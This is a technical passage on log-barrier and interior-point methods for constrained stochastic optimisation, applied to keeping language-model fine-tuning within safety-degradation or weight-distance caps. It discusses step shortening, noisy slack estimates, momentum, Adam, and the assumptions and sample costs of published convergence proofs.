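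Step shortening can do without trial steps if the algorithm knows how the constraint behaves. Curtis, Jiang and Wang use the bound

c(θ + αd) ≤ c(θ) + α∇c(θ)ᵀd + ½Lα²‖d‖²,

where d is the proposed direction and L limits how fast ∇c can change. They solve for the largest α that leaves a prescribed slack. The calculation is safe only with exact values of c and ∇c and a valid L.

With noisy gradients, shortening steps also changes where a run settles. At the barrier solution with η = 0.01, a rule that lets a step use at most 90% of the slack shortens some of the outward steps and none of the inward ones. The average step therefore goes inward by 0.001, a tenth of the slack, although the true gradient is zero. This is safer but raises the task loss somewhat. Curtis, Kungurtsev and colleagues dropped the fraction-to-the-boundary rule because a limit that depends on the current iterate makes convergence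 hard to prove under noise. They also dropped line search because it requires exact values of the loss.

Gradient clipping, which is common in network training, scales down any gradient longer than a chosen length G, so no step is longer than ηG. The developer can apply it without measuring the constraint, but whether a clipped step is safe still depends on the slack and how fast the slack changes. In the example, clipping at G = 0.5 with η = 0.01 limits each step to 0.005, about half the slack at the barrier solution. From there, the run cannot cross the boundary in one step and has about a 2% chance of crossing it in two. Clipping also limits the barrier's push when the slack is tiny, which prevents a large jump inward but slows the return to a safe distance.

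### Noise in the slack itself

The slack has been exact so far, but when the constraint caps average degradation, the algorithm has only a minibatch estimate, ŝ. If the true slack is 0.0099 and the minibatch error has a standard deviation of 0.005, about 2.4% of minibatches give a negative estimate. The barrier's slope then has the wrong sign even though the weights are feasible. An estimate of −0.0005 gives a slope of −20, and with η = 0.01 the next step moves the weight from 0.990 to 1.200.

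An error of 0.005 is optimistic. In the earlier hypothetical, where degradation has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, we would need a minibatch of 10,000 prompts to get an error that small.

A small error e in the slack changes the barrier's slope by about μe/s². Chen, Huang and colleagues make this scaling precise in a theorem. At the barrier solution the change equals λ²e/μ, so cutting μ tenfold makes the effect of the same error ten times larger. With λ = 1 and μ = 0.01, an error of 0.005 acts like gradient noise of about 0.5.

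Errors that never flip the sign of ŝ still bias the barrier gradient, because the average of 1/ŝ is not 1/s. Suppose the true slack is 0.0099, and half of the minibatches give an estimate of 0.0149 and half give 0.0049. The estimates average to the true slack, whose reciprocal is 101, but their own reciprocals are 67 and 204, which average 136. The barrier therefore pushes about a third too hard on average, and the point where the average gradient vanishes moves from a slack of 0.0099 to about 0.012. For small errors with variance v, the average push is too strong by a fraction of about v/s².

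If the errors in the slack estimate ŝ are normally distributed, 1/ŝ has no mean, because estimates arbitrarily close to zero are too common. The average barrier gradient therefore does not converge as more minibatches are added. It is better to average the slack estimates first and then take the reciprocal.

*Stochastic Penalty-Barrier Method for Constrained Machine Learning* (Bosák, Kliachkin and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same bias for barriers that become quadratic before the boundary and so stay defined beyond it. The paper proves that the bias makes the constraint stricter, so weights that satisfy the averaged minibatch version also satisfy the original. The shift is at most Var/(2Bp), where Var is the variance across examples, B is the batch size, and p is a parameter that controls the barrier's sharpness. Lowering p sharpens the barrier but raises this bound, so the method keeps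 p above a fixed minimum. With a variance of 0.25 and p = 0.1, the bound is 0.0125 for a batch of 100 but 0.125 for a batch of ten, which is more than twice a cap of 0.05. The result applies to the problem the method solves on average and does not guarantee that individual iterates are feasible.

### Momentum and Adam

Momentum replaces the gradient with a velocity that builds up over time:

v ← βv + g, θ ← θ − ηv,

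where g is the minibatch gradient and β is often 0.9. A steady gradient of 1 builds up a velocity of 10, so the run can reach the boundary with far more speed than the current gradient gives it. Take μ = 0.01 and η = 0.001, at which exact steps without momentum can never cross. Suppose the run arrives at a slack of 0.0022 with an outward velocity of 8.5. The gradient there pushes inward with a size of 3.5, but the new outward velocity is still 4.1, and the exact step ends at a violation of 0.0019.

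The effect of momentum on stability depends on the batch size. Andreyev, Ananthkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability*, trained image classifiers with step size η and momentum β and tracked the curvature along minibatch gradients. This curvature leveled off near 2(1 + β)/η with large batches and near 2(1 − β)/η with small ones. At β = 0.9, the two levels differ by a factor of 19. Their networks had no constraints, so applying this result to a barrier is an inference. If it holds there, a curvature of 103 at the same β would allow step sizes up to 0.037 with large batches but only 0.0019 with small ones.

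Their analysis explains the small-batch level by an effective step size of η/(1 − β), which is ten times η at β = 0.9. Momentum also amplifies the noise in our example. If we approximate φ by a quadratic near its minimum, with η = 0.001 and gradient noise of 1, the slack has a standard deviation of 0.0023 without momentum and 0.0071 with it, so the boundary is 4.4 standard deviations away without momentum and 1.4 with it. The true barrier is steeper than the quadratic on the side of the boundary, so these figures somewhat overstate the risk of crossing it, but adding momentum without lowering η clearly removes most of the safety margin.

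Adam, a standard optimizer for language models, keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and divides it by the square root of a running average of the squared gradient. Its stability therefore depends on the curvature after this rescaling. *Adaptive Gradient Methods at the Edge of Stability* (2022) observed that this curvature often rises to a threshold during training and stays there. *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) gives the threshold as (2/η)(1 + β₁)/(1 − β₁), or 38/η at the usual β₁ = 0.9. That is looser than the limit for plain gradient descent, but a stable step can still be longer than the slack and so violate the constraint. Stability also does not guarantee that the run settles. *Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) cites a proof that Adam can cycle forever even on a quadratic.

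Adam also seems to weaken the barrier, though this is an inference from its update formula and not a published result. Suppose the squared gradients have averaged 1, the running average of the gradient is near zero, and a sudden loss of slack produces a gradient of 20. Plain gradient descent would move the weight inward by 20η. Adam with its usual settings moves it by about 1.7η, and no single gradient can move it by much more than 3.2η, even though the barrier's push should grow without bound as the slack vanishes. A very large gradient also shortens later steps. A gradient of 200 raises the running average of squares from 1 to 41, which makes the following steps about six times shorter, and the average takes nearly 700 steps to fall by half.

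The same rescaling should make larger batches less useful. While noise dominates the gradient, a larger batch shrinks both the numerator and the denominator of Adam's update, so the random part of each step stays about the same size. Existing proofs do not settle this. Curtis, Kungurtsev and colleagues allow a separate scale for each variable but require the algorithm to fix it before drawing the current minibatch. Standard Adam does not meet this requirement because it uses the current gradient to compute the scale.

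### Predictions for real runs

The table gives the chance that one step from the barrier solution crosses the boundary, for plain gradient descent with η = 0.001, gradient noise of 1 and an exact slack.

| μ | Slack | Stable if η is below | Chance of crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0916 | 0.155 | practically zero |
| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.019 | practically zero |
| 0.003 | 0.0030 | 0.0059 | 0.14% |
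| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0020 | 16% |
| 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 46% |

Violations should therefore become more likely as μ falls at a fixed step size η and batch size, and the increase should be abrupt. If a run lowers μ on a schedule but keeps η fixed, most of its violations should come late. If η falls in proportion to μ, the risk from gradient noise should stay roughly constant.

A developer with one constraint who keeps μ fixed at a safe value accepts about μ of extra task loss, so a margin of five standard deviations adds about 5ηλ‖∇c‖σ, or 0.005 in the example. Smaller steps and larger batches reduce the extra loss needed for the same level of safety. *Learning to Price Electricity for Optimal Demand Response* (2026) lists numerical instability near the boundary and difficulty choosing the barrier weight as separate drawbacks of log barriers for neural networks. By this calculation they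 are largely one problem, because a weight small enough to add little task loss is also small enough to make the run unstable.

At the same η, runs with momentum should violate the constraint more often than runs without it. When the slack is estimated from minibatches, violations should also increase as the safety batch shrinks, with η, μ and the task batch fixed.

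## Convergence proofs when only the training loss is noisy

Several methods estimate the gradient of the task loss from minibatches but compute the constraints exactly. A run can then stay feasible despite noisy gradients by checking or bounding the slack before each step. Proving that the run still reaches a good solution is harder, because the algorithm loses progress whenever it shortens a step for safety.

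### A gap in the first proof

In 2008 Carbonetto and co-authors proposed an interior-point method that steps along noisy gradients, with step sizes small enough to keep every iterate feasible. They claimed it converges, but Curtis, Kungurtsev and colleagues found a gap in the argument.

Convergence proofs for stochastic gradient descent usually require the sum of the step sizes η_k to be infinite. Otherwise a run with bounded gradients can travel only a limited distance and may stop short of the solution. Step sizes of 1/k meet the requirement because their sum grows without bound. A feasibility rule multiplies each step by a factor γ_k of at most 1, so the requirement applies to the sum of γ_kη_k. If γ_k is also 1/k, the products are 1/k², which add up to only about 1.64 even over infinitely many steps.

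The 2008 proof assumed that the step sizes still sum to infinity after they are shortened. It did not rule out a run that drifts toward the boundary, has less and less room to move, and stalls there. The method's convergence guarantee was therefore unproven, though this does not show that the method fails in practice.

Curtis, Kungurtsev and colleagues closed the gap for bounds on individual weights. Before the run, they fix two sequences, the barrier weight μ_k and a minimum slack b_k, which fall to zero at the same rate. After step k, every slack must be at least b_k, so the iterates stay in an inner region that gradually expands to fill the feasible set.

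Suppose that no minibatch gradient of the loss exceeds G in any weight. The barrier pushes inward with strength μ/s, so a step can go toward the boundary only if G is greater than μ/s, or equivalently if the slack s is greater than μ/G. If b_k is half of μ_k/G, every outward step has at least μ_k/(2G) of room. The shortening factor then cannot shrink enough to make the total step length finite. But G includes the largest possible minibatch error, so the algorithm needs a known bound on that error.

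Fixing μ_k in advance also removes the need to test whether the gradient of φ is small enough to lower μ. Classical methods use this test, but it is unreliable when the gradient is estimated from a minibatch.

A simpler algorithm would take each step in full and then project the weights back to the nearest point with enough slack. Curtis, Kungurtsev and colleagues could not prove that this version converges, even with exact gradients and a strongly convex loss (one whose curvature never falls below a positive constant). Each step reduces the distance to the current barrier solution by a fraction proportional to μ_k. But at each step their bound also adds a term for the distance from the barrier solution to the true optimum, which is proportional to μ_k too. The two effects balance, so the bound levels off above zero. The added term is probably too large, since the barrier solution moves much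 less than μ_k in one step, and they say a different analysis might succeed.

They tested their method on 43 classification datasets, using logistic regression and networks with one hidden layer and up to 4.7 million weights. Every weight had to stay between −1 and 1. After one pass through the data, the method compared well with projected stochastic gradient descent, and after 1,000 passes the two were about equally reliable. They estimated the constants in the step-size rule from 500 trial steps and the error bound from 100 minibatches at the starting weights, but the proof requires true bounds.

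### The single-loop method, step by step

Curtis, Jiang and Wang extended the repair to nonlinear constraints. Their method is "single-loop" because it lowers μ at every step instead of minimizing φ separately for each value of μ.

A step begins with a minibatch gradient g of the task loss. The algorithm adds the exact gradient of the barrier:

q = g + Σ (μ_k/s_i) ∇c_i.

It then picks a direction d whose length is proportional to q's and whose angle with −q is safely below 90 degrees. The simplest choice is d = −q. The algorithm may also rescale q with a matrix, as long as it fixes the matrix before drawing the minibatch.

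The direction must also lead away from every nearly active constraint. A constraint counts as nearly active if its slack is below aμ_k, where a is a constant between b₀/μ₁ and 1. For each of them the method requires

∇c_iᵀd ≤ −p‖d‖

with a fixed p > 0, so the slack must grow at a rate proportional to the length of the step. With bounds on single weights, the barrier produces this effect automatically, because each barrier term acts on one weight. With general constraints, the push away from one boundary can drive the weights toward another.

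The step size comes next. It is proportional to k^(t_α)/L_k, where t_α is a negative exponent and L_k limits the curvature of φ in the current inner region. Apart from constants,

L_k = ℓ + Cμ_k/b_k²,

where ℓ is the curvature bound for the loss and C depends on how fast the constraints and their gradients can change.

Finally, the algorithm uses the quadratic bound on c from the previous section to shorten the step so that every slack stays at or above b_k. Suppose the distance from the original weights is capped at 1, written as ‖θ − θ₀‖² ≤ 1, and the run is at distance 0.9, so its slack is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. A proposed outward move of 0.2 would end at distance 1.1. If b_k is 0.01, the algorithm keeps 47% of the move and stops at distance 0.995.

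As the previous section showed, shortening outward steps more than inward ones biases a noisy run. Curtis, Jiang and Wang limit this bias by keeping γ_k within a preset band that narrows as μ_k falls.

### How fast everything must shrink

The barrier weight and the minimum slack both follow kᵗ, with the same negative exponent t. The ratio μ_k/b_k² therefore grows like k^(−t), and the step size shrinks like k^(t + t_α). The proof places three conditions on the exponents:

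- t + t_α ≥ −1, so that the steps have an infinite total.
- t + 2t_α < −1, so that the accumulated effect of gradient noise stays finite.
- 2t + t_α < −1, so that the accumulated bias from shortening stays finite.

Curtis, Jiang and Wang give t = −0.99 and t_α = −0.01 as one valid choice. The sums are then −1, −1.01 and −1.99, and the steps shrink like 1/k. Adding the last two conditions gives t + t_α < −2/3, so the steps always shrink faster than k^(−2/3). The table compares four valid choices, with the first step size and barrier weight both set to 1.

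| t | t_α | Step size at step 1,000 | Barrier weight at step 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.99 | −0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0011 |
| −0.75 | −0.25 | 0.001 | 0.0056 |
| −0.70 | −0.151 | 0.0028 | 0.0079 |
| −0.34 | −0.34 | 0.0091 | 0.095 |

Slower decay of the barrier weight keeps the steps longer but also leaves the weight larger. With one constraint, a barrier weight of 0.095 can leave the task loss up to 0.095 above its constrained minimum, even if the run finds the barrier solution exactly.

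The constants slow the run further. In the earlier problem of minimizing ½(θ − 2)² subject to θ ≤ 1, starting from θ = 0, the step size is about 0.09/k when μ₁ = 1, b₀ = 0.3 and the exponents are −0.99 and −0.01. Even with exact gradients and no shortened steps, the run reaches only θ ≈ 0.82 after 1,000 steps. Plain gradient descent with η = 0.01 and μ = 0.01 passes that point in fewer than 60 steps.

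A small starting slack makes this worse. The minimum slack b₀ cannot exceed the starting slack, and μ₁ must be several times b₀ for the direction condition to hold. With that ratio fixed, the early step size is roughly proportional to b₀. A fine-tuning run that starts with a slack of 0.05 would have to take early steps about a sixth as long as those of a run with b₀ = 0.3.

### What the theorem guarantees

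The proof gives two results of very different strength. The first is that every iterate in every run is strictly feasible. This follows from the shortening rule, which uses only the constraint values, their gradients and a bound on how fast those gradients change. An unusual minibatch or a wrong estimate of ℓ can therefore prevent convergence but cannot cause a constraint violation.

The second result, on optimality, is that with probability 1 the gradient of φ comes arbitrarily close to zero infinitely often over an endless run. The gradient may grow in between, so the theorem does not guarantee a small gradient at the last iterate of a finite run or identify which iterates have one. If the iterates with vanishing gradients approach a point where the gradients of the constraints with zero slack are linearly independent, that point satisfies the KKT conditions. Under similar conditions, stochastic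 gradient descent without constraints has the stronger guarantee that the gradient converges to zero. Curtis, Kungurtsev and colleagues explain that the argument does not carry over because the barrier's curvature is unbounded.

The proof also implies a convergence rate, though Curtis, Jiang and Wang do not state one. Their inequalities bound the sum of the expected squared gradients of φ, each weighted by k^(t + t_α). If the weights are 1/k, the smallest expected squared gradient in the first K steps is at most a constant divided by about log K, so going from 1,000 steps to a million only halves the bound.

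### Tests of the single-loop method

Curtis, Jiang and Wang first ran the method with exact gradients on a standard collection of optimization problems. They excluded 10 of the 396 problems with a suitable form because of evaluation errors, and another 59 because a preliminary algorithm found no strictly feasible start. The method lowered the loss within 20,000 steps on each of the remaining 327, and most runs ended much closer to stationarity than they began.

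They then added normally distributed noise to the gradients in a convex problem with a cone-shaped feasible set. The loss started at 1,805.6 and fell to 631.1 with exact gradients. The noisy runs ended at almost the same value, even though the proof assumes bounded noise and normal noise is unbounded.

The third test is the closest to fine-tuning. It trained a network with one hidden layer of 512 units to classify mushrooms as edible or poisonous, with the squared norm of the weights capped at 100. With exact gradients, the loss fell from 0.693 to 0.00778. Ten runs with minibatches of 256 ended between 0.00775 and 0.00783, so the noise had almost no effect on the final loss here.

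These runs did not follow the theory exactly. They used rough estimates of the smoothness constants from points sampled around the start. The noisy runs could also lengthen a step up to tenfold when enough slack remained, which the theorem does not allow. When a direction failed the test for nearly active constraints, the program doubled the initial barrier weight, up to a limit of 10,000. The results are good evidence that the method can work on a small network with a simple constraint, but they do not test the decay rules at the strength the proof requires.

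### Would a fine-tuned language model meet the assumptions?

How well fine-tuning meets the proofs' assumptions depends mostly on the constraint. A cap on the distance from the original weights comes close to meeting all of them, while a cap on average degradation fails several.

**Exact constraint values and gradients.** Computing the distance from θ₀ and its gradient takes one pass over the weights, while computing average degradation and its gradient takes a pass over the whole safety set. With 10,000 safety prompts and a task minibatch of 32 examples, every step processes more than 300 times as many examples for the constraint as for the loss. A developer could instead compute the constraint exactly on 100 fixed prompts, but the guarantee would then cover only those prompts.

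Both caps allow a strictly feasible start if they are relative to the reference model and greater than zero. A cap on the norm of the weights themselves, like the one in the mushroom test, may not, because a pretrained model can start outside it.

**Unbiased gradients with bounded error.** Random minibatches give unbiased gradients. The distance cap keeps the weights inside a ball, so with a finite dataset and a smooth network, the gradient error is also bounded, but the developer does not know the bound. Gradient clipping would give a known bound but introduce bias, since clipped gradients no longer average to the true gradient.

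**Known smoothness constants.** To guarantee feasibility, the developer needs to know only the constraint's smoothness constants. For the squared distance, the gradient changes at a rate of exactly 2, so the developer can apply the shortening rule without guessing. For degradation, the constant is unknown, and the developer would have to test trial steps instead, each requiring another pass over the safety set. The task loss's constant ℓ is unknown in both cases, which weakens the convergence result but does not affect feasibility.

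Curtis, Jiang and Wang call the direction condition a nonstandard assumption and concede that the ratio μ₁/b₀ it requires may depend on constants not known in advance. A single distance cap can satisfy the condition. With a radius of 1 and minibatch gradient norms of at most 10, the barrier's gradient outweighs the minibatch gradient near the boundary if μ₁ is somewhat more than five times b₀.

Two constraints can make the condition impossible to meet. Curtis, Jiang and Wang describe a feasible region, 0 ≤ x₁ ≤ x₂², that narrows to a point at the origin. Near that point the two constraint gradients are almost opposite, so the barrier terms counteract each other and no fixed ratio is enough. Something similar could happen to a model with one cap on how many harmful requests it stops refusing and another on how many harmless requests it starts refusing, if nearly every update that lowers one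 number raises the other.

For distance caps, the theory predicts that a run that shortens its steps in this way will not violate the cap at any iterate, whatever the minibatch noise, apart from rounding errors. It makes no prediction about degradation measured on minibatches, because that constraint is itself noisy, and proofs that allow for noisy constraints need other tools.

### Newer methods and what they give up

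*A Trust-Region Interior-Point Stochastic Sequential Quadratic Programming Method* (Fang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drops several of these requirements. Its method can start from an infeasible model, allows biased gradient estimates and noise with infinite variance, and needs no prescribed decay rate for the barrier weight μ. Each step minimizes a quadratic model of the barrier problem within a trust region of radius Δ. The method accepts the step if the estimated improvement is a large enough share of the improvement the quadratic model predicted, and otherwise shrinks Δ. A separate gradient sample determines when μ may fall.

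The main drawback of this method is that a model stopped partway through fine-tuning may violate the constraints, because the method, like the infeasible methods described earlier, keeps only its slack variables positive.

Accurate estimates also require many samples. With a fixed probability, the gradient error must be at most proportional to the radius Δ, and the loss error at most proportional to Δ². For ordinary averages with finite variance, reducing Δ tenfold therefore requires a gradient sample 100 times larger and a loss sample 10,000 times larger. The permitted loss error also falls as the smallest slack variable approaches zero.

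In return, the convergence result is more useful, because a developer can identify the iterates it covers and keep one of them. With probability 1, the error in the KKT conditions, which includes any constraint violation, goes to zero along the iterates at which the algorithm lowers μ. The proof still requires exact constraint values and gradients. Fang and colleagues also assume that no slack variable w shrinks faster than μ, or equivalently that the multipliers μ/w stay bounded.

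Another approach, from *A Retrospective-Approximation Interior-Point Method* (Curtis, Khatti and Robinson, 2026), is to draw a sample of training examples, hold it fixed, and solve the resulting problem approximately with a deterministic interior-point method. The method then draws a larger sample and continues from the previous solution. While the sample is fixed, the loss has no noise, so line searches and stationarity tests work again. In the paper's experiments, the method used less computing time on larger problems than an earlier retrospective-approximation method built on a different solver.

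This approach only partly suits fine-tuning. Each sampled problem takes repeated passes over the same examples, and the samples must keep growing, whereas developers often tune a language model with only a few passes in total. The method also uses slack variables, so it does not keep the iterates feasible, and it can stop at an infeasible point where no small move reduces the violation. A developer could avoid this infeasibility while still fixing the sample by starting from the reference model and solving each sampled problem with a feasible method, provided the constraint is exact.

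Conic interior-point methods use the shape of the constraint, which requires some linear function of the variables to lie in a cone. A cap on the distance from θ₀ can take this form. A stochastic version can scale each noisy direction to fit inside the Dikin ellipsoid, the safe region described earlier, so the iterate stays feasible even if the gradient is badly wrong. With a cap of 1 and the run at distance 0.9, the barrier −log(1 − ‖θ − θ₀‖²) allows an outward step of just under 0.1, which nearly reaches the cap.

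This removes the need for separate smoothness constants for the constraint and, at least for feasibility, for a bound on the gradient error. But the developer has to compute the barrier's Hessian or its effect on a vector, which takes little computation for a ball but can take a lot for more complicated cones. Average degradation is not a conic constraint in the network's weights, so these methods cannot cap it directly.

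## Convergence proofs when the constraint is noisy too

A cap on average degradation covers many prompts, but a training run can usually check only a sample of them at each step. The step-shortening rules in the previous section require the exact slack, so they no longer work as stated. Several methods instead use an estimate low enough that the true slack probably exceeds it. These methods need very large samples near the boundary, and their guarantees hold only with high probability.

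### A step that uses at most half the slack

Usmanova and colleagues developed log-barrier stochastic gradient descent (LB-SGD) for systems where the user can only take noisy measurements of the constraints. They assume noise in the values and gradients of both the loss and the constraints. Value measurements must be right on average, gradient measurements may be slightly biased, and large errors must be about as rare as under a normal distribution.

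At each step the algorithm takes a batch of measurements, averages them and computes the barrier gradient g from the averages. For each constraint it then computes two cautious numbers. The first is a lower confidence bound s_low on the slack, which is the estimated slack minus a multiple of its standard error. The second is an upper confidence bound v on how fast the slack changes per unit of distance along g. If L limits how fast the constraint's gradient can change, a move of length r uses up at most rv + ½Lr² of the slack. LB-SGD therefore requires

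r ≤ s_low/(2v + √(L s_low)),

which keeps the loss of slack at or below half of s_low.

Suppose s_low is 0.05 and L is 1. A run heading straight for the boundary (v = 1) is allowed to move 0.022, while a run moving parallel to the boundary (v = 0) is allowed to move 0.22. Hinder and Ye's rule assumes the fastest possible change in every direction, so if that rate is 1, it would allow 0.025 in both cases.

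LB-SGD also limits the step size to the inverse of a curvature bound for φ, and this limit is often the stricter one. In the earlier problem of minimizing ½(θ − 2)² subject to θ ≤ 1, the curvature bound at the barrier solution for μ = 0.01 is about 817, even with exact measurements. So the step size can be at most 0.0012, about a sixteenth of the stability limit for plain gradient descent.

The next iterate stays feasible as long as the confidence bounds and L are valid, even if the estimates are inaccurate. But if s_low is zero or negative, the algorithm cannot certify any step as safe. If the algorithm subtracts three standard errors, a valid interval guarantees a positive s_low only when the true slack exceeds six standard errors. When degradation has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, that takes more than 3,600 prompts per step at a slack of 0.05 and more than 90,000 at a slack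 of 0.01.

For nonconvex problems, LB-SGD takes on the order of ε⁻⁷ measurements to find a point that satisfies the KKT conditions to within ε. It takes on the order of ε⁻³ steps, and the error in the measured slack at each step has to be of order ε². Because averaging reduces error only with the square root of the sample size, each step needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ measurements. Halving ε therefore multiplies the total by 128.

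### Near-optimal policies without convexity

Ni and Kamgarpour (2023), in *A safe exploration approach to constrained Markov decision processes*, applied LB-SGD to constrained reinforcement learning, where an agent chooses a sequence of actions to collect rewards and must keep other expected totals above given limits. The agent's policy gives each action its probability. The algorithm runs the current policy many times and averages the results. It stops each run after a fixed number of actions, which causes a small bias, and widens the confidence bounds to cover that bias.

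Their main advance is that the last policy is close to the best feasible one, although the problem is not convex in the weights. The proof bounds the gap in reward by the sum of

- mμ, the same loss as in the convex theory,
- a term for how far the chosen class of policies falls short of all possible policies,
- a multiple of the length of ∇φ.

A run that makes ∇φ small therefore cannot be stuck at a poor stationary point, as long as the second term is small and the multiple in the third term is moderate.

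The multiple in the third term depends on the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a change in the weights alters the policy's probabilities. Ni and Kamgarpour assume that the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of this matrix stays above a fixed positive number, and the multiple is inversely proportional to that number. They also prove that the assumption fails for softmax policies, including neural ones, as the policy becomes nearly deterministic. For a choice between two actions controlled by one weight, the Fisher information is q(1 − q), where q is the probability of the first action. It falls from 0.25 at q = 0.5 to 0.001 at q = 0.999. Language models choose each word fragment through a softmax, and a well-trained model often assigns nearly all the probability to one way of beginning a refusal. The optimality guarantee is therefore weakest for the kind of behavior a safety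 constraint is meant to preserve. Restricting the weights to a bounded region would restore the assumption, but the smallest nonzero eigenvalue might still be very small.

The number of sampled runs is of order ε⁻⁶. Ni and Kamgarpour compare this with a primal-dual method that needs ε⁻⁴ but guarantees only zero violation on average. At ε = 0.1 the difference is a factor of 100, ignoring constants. Usmanova and colleagues report a larger factor for safety, ε⁻³ for convex problems, but they compare against methods that know the constraints in advance and use only function values. Nobody has proved that keeping every iterate feasible requires this much extra sampling. Ni and Kamgarpour leave open whether the extra sampling comes from that requirement or from their algorithm and its analysis.

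### Why the slack must be known more precisely than the gradients

Chen, Huang and colleagues extended this approach to yes-or-no human judgments. Their method is "zeroth-order": it estimates gradients by comparing the model's answers with those of slightly altered copies. Earlier zeroth-order methods altered the model in a single random direction at each step. Their estimates are right on average, but any one can be far off, so it isn't enough to certify that a particular step is safe. The new method uses a separate direction for each pair of answers. It also generates both answers in a pair from the same random numbers, so any difference between them comes from the difference between the two models.

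The method uses the half-slack rule and also computes the barrier gradient with the lower bound s_low, where LB-SGD uses the plain estimate. Dividing by a smaller slack makes the barrier gradient larger, so errors in the slack estimate strengthen the push away from the limit instead of weakening it.

Their noise-amplification theorem bounds the resulting error in the barrier gradient. Let w_g be the largest error in any estimated gradient and w_s the largest error in any estimated slack, and let L₀ be the fastest rate at which the loss or any constraint can change. If w_s is at most an eighth of the smallest slack, the error in the barrier gradient is at most

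w_g(1 + Σ 4μ/(3s_i)) + Σ 8μL₀w_s/(3s_i²).

The two parts come from the numerator and the denominator of the barrier's gradient, (μ/s)∇c. The barrier multiplies an error in ∇c by about μ/s and, as found earlier, an error in the slack s by about μ/s². Near the barrier solution the slack is roughly proportional to μ, so as μ falls, μ/s stays about constant while μ/s² grows like 1/μ. With L₀ = 1 and s = μ = 0.01, the bound multiplies gradient errors by 2.3 and slack errors by 267. At s = μ = 0.001, the factors are 2.3 and 2,667.

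The proof requires the total error to stay below μ/4, because the algorithm stops when the estimated barrier gradient is shorter than μ/2. The gradients therefore need to be accurate only to order μ, but the slack must be accurate to order μ². Cutting μ tenfold means measuring the slack a hundred times more precisely, which takes 10,000 times as many samples.

### The guaranteed minimum slack

These accuracy requirements would be useless if the slack could become arbitrarily small during the run. Chen, Huang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every slack stays at or above κμ, where

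κ = (3/2)(p/(18mL₀))ᵐ.

Here m is the number of constraints. The constraint qualification requires a direction that increases each small slack at a rate of at least p. Since p cannot exceed L₀, the best case is p = L₀.

| Constraints | κ in the best case | κ if p is a tenth of L₀ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.0083 |
| 2 | 0.0012 | 0.000012 |
| 3 | 0.0000095 | 0.0000000095 |

With one constraint, the guaranteed slack is at best μ/12, which is 0.00083 when μ = 0.01. With three constraints, it falls to about 0.0000001.

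κ shrinks exponentially because the proof controls the product of the small slacks and not each slack separately. Once the smallest slack falls below a certain fraction of μ, the barrier's push dominates the step, and the proof shows that the product of the nearly exhausted slacks does not decrease. But one slack can still shrink while another grows. Take two constraints with μ = 0.01 in the best case. When the run enters this danger zone, both slacks are at least 0.00042, because the last step from outside the zone at most halved them. Their product is then at least 1.7 × 10⁻⁷. If one slack grows to 0.015, the largest value that the proof has to allow for, the other could fall to 0.000012. Each further constraint gives the run another slack that can grow at the expense of the smallest one.

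This exponential loss applies only to the iterates on the way to a stationary point. Ni and Kamgarpour prove that at any stationary point of φ every slack is at least μp/(mL₀), provided μ is small enough. With three constraints, this bound is at best μ/3, about 35,000 times the guarantee for the earlier iterates. Real runs may never come near the lower guarantee. In a test with three constraints and μ = 0.05, where the theorem's guaranteed minimum slack is below 0.0000005, the smallest slack that Chen, Huang and colleagues recorded was about 0.08.

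Without the constraint qualification, even this weak guarantee fails. Ni and Kamgarpour give an example in which the slack falls to the order of exp(−1/μ), which at μ = 0.01 is about 10⁻⁴³, too small to measure from any sample.

### What the accuracy costs

To come within about ε of the best reward, Chen, Huang and colleagues set μ = ε/m. The run then takes on the order of ε⁻² steps. Each step needs on the order of ε⁻⁴ trajectories (sampled conversations or answers) to measure the slack to order ε², so the total is on the order of ε⁻⁶ trajectories. Each trajectory also needs on the order of ε⁻² human judgments, because converting the share of "yes" answers into a score causes a bias that shrinks only when more people judge the same trajectory. The leading term for human queries is therefore ε⁻⁸.

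| Result | What the run reaches | Leading cost | Effect of halving ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usmanova and colleagues, nonconvex | approximate KKT point | ε⁻⁷ measurements | 128 times |
| Usmanova and colleagues, convex | near-optimal loss | ε⁻⁶ measurements | 64 times |
| Ni and Kamgarpour | near-optimal policy | ε⁻⁶ trajectories | 64 times |
| Chen, Huang and colleagues | near-optimal policy | ε⁻⁶ trajectories | 64 times |
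| Chen, Huang and colleagues | near-optimal policy | ε⁻⁸ human queries | 256 times |

The full bounds are ε⁻⁶ + d³ε⁻⁵ trajectories and ε⁻⁸ + d⁵ε⁻⁷ queries, where d is the number of trainable weights. The leading terms do not depend on d, but the second terms do. With eight trainable weights, d³ is 512, so the second trajectory term is larger until ε falls below about 0.002. With a million weights, it is larger at any accuracy a developer could want. The terms containing d come from inferring gradients from comparisons, so a developer who can compute gradients by backpropagation, the standard method for networks, avoids them.

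The constants are also far too large for any developer to use the proof to choose a batch size. For one constraint in the best case, with L₀ = 1 and μ = 0.01, the proof requires a slack error below about 3 × 10⁻⁸. If degradation has a standard deviation of 0.5 across prompts, reducing even the standard error to that level takes more than 200 trillion prompts at every step. At μ = 0.1 it still takes more than 20 billion. The bound on the number of trajectories scales roughly as κ⁻⁶, so going from one constraint to three multiplies it by well over 10²⁰. The theorems are useful for showing how the required accuracy changes with μ, and for the half-slack rule, which works at any sample size that gives a positive s_low.

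### Testing the assumptions on a real network

Fine-tuning under a relative cap easily meets one of the theorem's assumptions, that the starting point is known and has positive slack. The theorem also requires μ to be no larger than that starting slack, which a developer can arrange.

The assumption of known smoothness is much harder to satisfy. Chen, Huang and colleagues assume that the first and second derivatives of the log-probabilities stay below fixed limits for all possible weights. This holds for a softmax with a separate weight for every choice, but not for deep networks in general, because their layers multiply one another and the derivatives can grow with the weights. Usmanova and colleagues argue that one can at least estimate L for networks with smooth activation functions, but that the fastest rate of change, L₀, is harder to estimate because it depends on the size of the region.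 The common ReLU activation function has a kink at zero, so networks that use it have gradients that jump, and no finite L exists.

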